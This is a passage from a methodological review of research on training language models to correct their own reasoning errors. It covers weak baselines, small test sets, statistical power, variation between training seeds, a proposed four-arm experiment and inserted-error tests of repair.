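Jiang and colleagues also removed a part of their reward unrelated to repair, the rule that a response in the wrong format earns nothing. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 52.2% to 39.1%, the same drop as when they removed the reward for gains between versions. On HumanEval it fell to 84.8%, below the untrained model's 89.0%. Part of ReflexiCoder's lead over its pass-or-fail baseline may therefore come from this rule.

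### Small models and easy tests

Palandye and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Models that small often make arithmetic errors, and a reward for matching each intermediate result corrects them. A larger model makes fewer of these errors, and its other mistakes, such as a false assumption early in a proof, may not produce a wrong number at any step. PROGRS improved a 7-billion-parameter model less than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from fixing basic errors.

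Another problem is that some of the test sets are small. The AIME exam has 30 questions a year, so the gap on AIME 2024 between PROGRS (12.0%) and the outcome-only arm with twice as many rollouts (8.7%) is one question. On AIME 2025, the outcome-only arm with 8 rollouts did best. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues treat these results as "directional evidence". They also state that PROGRS had higher accuracy than other ways of using step scores on all six benchmarks, but their own results show one alternative ahead on AIME 2024, by 13.3% to 10.7%, and on AMC 2023, by half a percentage point.

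The tests of reasoning quality are smaller still. Palandye and colleagues found an 18-point gap in sound reasoning, but with 45 responses per arm its standard error is nearly 10 points, so it is only borderline evidence. On the same 45 questions, the process-only model matched a smaller share of the reference steps (64%) than the outcome-only model did (77%), even though the process-only model was trained only to match those steps.

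### An outcome-only arm that had less help

Researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the baseline. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues chose their training problems through a preliminary test on MATH500, one of the benchmarks they later reported. Training on the hardest problems gave 73.7%, against 73.0% and 72.4% for the next two difficulty levels. Their outcome-only arms scored 68.4% and 69.7%, so they apparently ran the preliminary test with PROGRS, their own method. The outcome reward might have done better with easier problems, where fewer groups of rollouts fail entirely.

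A short training run also favours a method that learns quickly. Gan and colleagues made one pass through 8,000 problems, or about 500 updates if each used 16 problems, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. After the shorter run, the outcome-only arm was no better than the untrained model on AIME, where RSP made all of its gain. The comparison is a fair test of which reward did more in a short run, but it doesn't show whether the outcome reward would have caught up with more training. That would matter more to a developer with a large budget.

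### Longer responses and better first answers

One arm of a comparison can score higher because it writes more text at test time. SCoRe's model writes a second answer, and Palandye and colleagues' process-only model writes longer solutions. The process-only model is so small that its whole gain may come from the extra written arithmetic.

ReflexiCoder is a useful exception because its reviews did not increase token use, so extra length can't explain the trained model's advantage. On HumanEval, the untrained Qwen3-8B used 4,170 tokens per problem, the trained model answering once used 3,455, and the trained model with a review used 2,215. The review prompt evidently also shortens the reasoning before the review.

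Training can raise final accuracy by improving first answers, without improving self-correction. If we compared only the untrained model with the trained model with review, we would credit self-correction for all 11 extra HumanEval problems, when nine of them came from better first programs. Reporting the accuracy of the first and final answers for every arm, as Kumar and colleagues did, separates the two effects.

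### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model is right half the time, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(0.5 × 0.5/n). For a 30-question AIME test set this is 0.091, or about 9 points, so a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 40% or 60%. Sampling 16 answers per question removes much of the luck in individual answers, but not the uncertainty from testing only 30 questions.

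To plan a comparison, a researcher chooses the smallest difference worth finding, d, and how often the test should find it. The usual choice is to detect a real difference 80% of the time while raising a false alarm 5% of the time. With independent samples for each arm, the number of questions per arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two rates. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, n is about 9,800. None of the benchmarks in the table above comes near this size.

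Testing both arms on the same questions reduces the number. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these say nothing about which is better. What matters is D, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The number needed is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d²

| Share of questions on which the arms disagree (D) | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
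| 50% (as with independent samples) | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 10% | 1,960 |

With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect is 4 points. Removing SCoRe's bonus cost 1.8.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) shows how to do the analysis. It examines a language model that judges written solutions, using 720 solutions and four damaged copies of each. It compares the judge's verdicts on different versions of the same solutions with an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the pairs where the verdicts differ and checks whether the judge favors one version more often than chance would explain.

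The SCoRe result shows why totals aren't enough to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. The version with the bonus solved nine more problems than the version without it. If it solved nine that the other missed and missed none that the other solved, chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If it solved 29 that the other missed and missed 20 that the other solved, the probability would be about 25%. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, but researchers can show how the problems were split by publishing which ones each version solved.

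### Why more questions can't replace more training runs

Two training runs with the same reward, data and model will end at different accuracies, because training depends on random choices, such as which rollouts the model samples. A random seed fixes those choices, so repeating a run with different choices is called training with several seeds. Testing a trained model on more problems measures its accuracy more precisely, but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

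Suppose accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two arms with identical rewards and one run each would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, even on a test with unlimited questions. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with the same error rates as before would take about nine runs per arm, or about four if the standard deviation were 1 point.

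These standard deviations are made up, and the studies in the table don't allow a reliable estimate. Palandye and colleagues ran each arm once and call their 10-point gap "indicative rather than statistically confirmed". Their test had 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap that large, but variation between runs might.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation over "ten independent runs", but it is unclear whether these were ten trainings, which would answer the objection, or ten tests of one model. They describe the spread in one of their results as variation across evaluation runs, which suggests repeated tests. However, they had the model choose the most likely token every time, so ten tests of one model should have agreed almost exactly, and the standard deviation on AIME 2024 reached 4 points. If the runs were separate trainings, the 5-point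 gap on MATH500 is solid, because the standard deviations there are below 1 point. If they were repeated tests, the gap has the same weakness as the others.

### A four-arm test

A better experiment would train one model in four ways:

- With an outcome reward.
- With an outcome reward and a length penalty.
- With an outcome reward and step rewards that treat everything after the first error as wrong.
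- With an outcome reward and step rewards that give credit again once the model has repaired the error.

The outcome arm and the repair-blind arm differ in how much feedback the model gets. The two step-reward arms, repair-blind and repair-crediting, get equally dense feedback and differ only in how they treat repairs. Step rewards can also change how much a model writes, so there is a length-penalty arm. If that arm saves as many tokens as the repair-crediting arm with the same accuracy, the savings don't require a reward for recovery.

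Gan and colleagues have already built both step-reward arms, RSP and a repair-blind version that drops the repair term but keeps the same architecture and training labels. The repair-blind version gives repairs a low score, which denies them credit and also teaches the model that they are bad steps. A variant that leaves the steps after an error unscored would show whether the benefit comes from crediting repairs or only from no longer penalising them.

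All arms would also need the same starting model, problems and limit on response length. The researchers would scale the rewards so that the average update is the same size in each arm, and try the same number of settings for each. They would give the outcome arms extra rollouts to match the compute that the reward model uses. They would record accuracy throughout training and continue until it stops rising, to distinguish faster learning from higher final accuracy.

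With nine runs per arm, the experiment takes 36 training runs. That is feasible for a 4-billion-parameter model trained for about 500 updates per run, but less so for longer training. The table shows how the researchers might interpret some possible results. "Repairs" means the share of inserted errors that the model fixes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both step-reward arms are more accurate than the outcome arm, and all repair equally often | Denser feedback improved first answers |
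| The repair-crediting arm repairs more and is more accurate than the repair-blind arm | Credit for repairs taught useful recovery |
| The repair-crediting arm repairs more but is no more accurate | The model recovers better but makes more errors, or seldom makes the kind it can repair |
| The outcome arm reaches the same accuracy and repair rate with longer training | Step rewards only speed up learning |

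### Measuring repair with inserted errors

Accuracy can't distinguish the first two rows of that table. To measure repair directly, researchers can give every arm the same partial solutions with errors already in them. This also requires fewer test problems. Detecting a difference between repair rates of 10% and 15%, for example, takes about 680 faulty solutions per arm. If researchers relied on the models' own errors instead, and 30% of first answers were wrong, they would need nearly 2,300 questions, and each arm would be repairing a different set of errors.

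Several teams have used inserted errors. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) changes one step in each correct solution, either altering a number slightly or reversing an operation. In the baker problem, these changes might give "84 − 27 = 54" or "84 + 27 = 111". The model then continues from the altered step, and the researchers record how accuracy depends on the error's position. They modelled both kinds of error on mistakes the model had made on its own.

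#### Ability and habit

A model may leave an error alone because it can't see the problem, or because it doesn't look. Tsui separates these by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of identical errors in its own output, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 0.65. This is close to the 64.5% average that Tsui found across 14 open models not trained to reason at length. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These models mostly had the ability to fix the errors but didn't use it unprompted.

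In the four-arm test, researchers could run the inserted errors with and without an added "Wait". If the arms differ only when "Wait" is absent, the reward has taught the model when to check. If they also differ when it is present, the reward has probably improved the repair itself too.

Reasoning models do not necessarily pass such tests. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted a wrong line of reasoning into the thinking of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were far less accurate than when they solved the same questions from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot, but they still did much worse than with a fresh start. The comparison with a fresh start is worth copying because it shows how much harm the error did. However, the wrong reasoning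 came from a smaller model and ran all the way to a wrong answer, so the test resembles recovering from a finished wrong solution, which *FoE* found much harder than catching an error midway.

#### Repairing the error or ignoring it

A right final answer after an inserted error doesn't prove that the model repaired the error. The model may have ignored the written text and solved the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by hiding the question, so that the model must answer from the faulty reasoning alone. In another version, the reasoning ends immediately after the error, so the model cannot write a repair. If it does equally well in that version, it did not need a written repair to reach the answer.

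An agent can also complete a task without correcting an error. *SecondChance* (2026) starts AI agents from 129 points at which something has already gone wrong, and separately scores whether they correct the error and whether they recover completely. Even with a repair plan, agents corrected the error in 11% of runs and recovered completely in 5%. In AppWorld, one of the three test environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error uncorrected. The two scores rank models differently. In another environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors but never recovered completely, while a Qwen model corrected 8% and recovered completely in 5% of runs.

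For mathematics, a program could check that the model replaces 54 with 57 and that later steps use 57. The test should also include error-free copies of the same solutions, as Kou and colleagues did, to catch models that "correct" everything. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) does not penalise a needless correction if the corrected step is right, so its measure can't detect this kind of overcorrection.

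#### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own. If a model writes 54 by mistake, that number was a plausible output for it, but a researcher who inserts 54 may be adding a number the model would never have written. *Synthetic Error Injection* therefore measures repair separately on errors the researchers generated and errors the fine-tuned model made, in tests of 1,000 problems per task.

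Tsui found a large difference between inserted errors and models' own errors. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' ability. This is a harsh test because it excludes every error that a model had caught on its own, but it shows that a high repair rate on inserted errors doesn't guarantee a high rate on a model's own errors.

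The four-arm test would need both kinds of error. Researchers could compare the arms fairly on a shared set of inserted errors, and use errors from each arm's own responses to check whether the advantage holds in normal use. To avoid Tsui's selection effect, they would cut each response off just after its first error, whether or not the model went on to fix it, and have the model continue from there several times.
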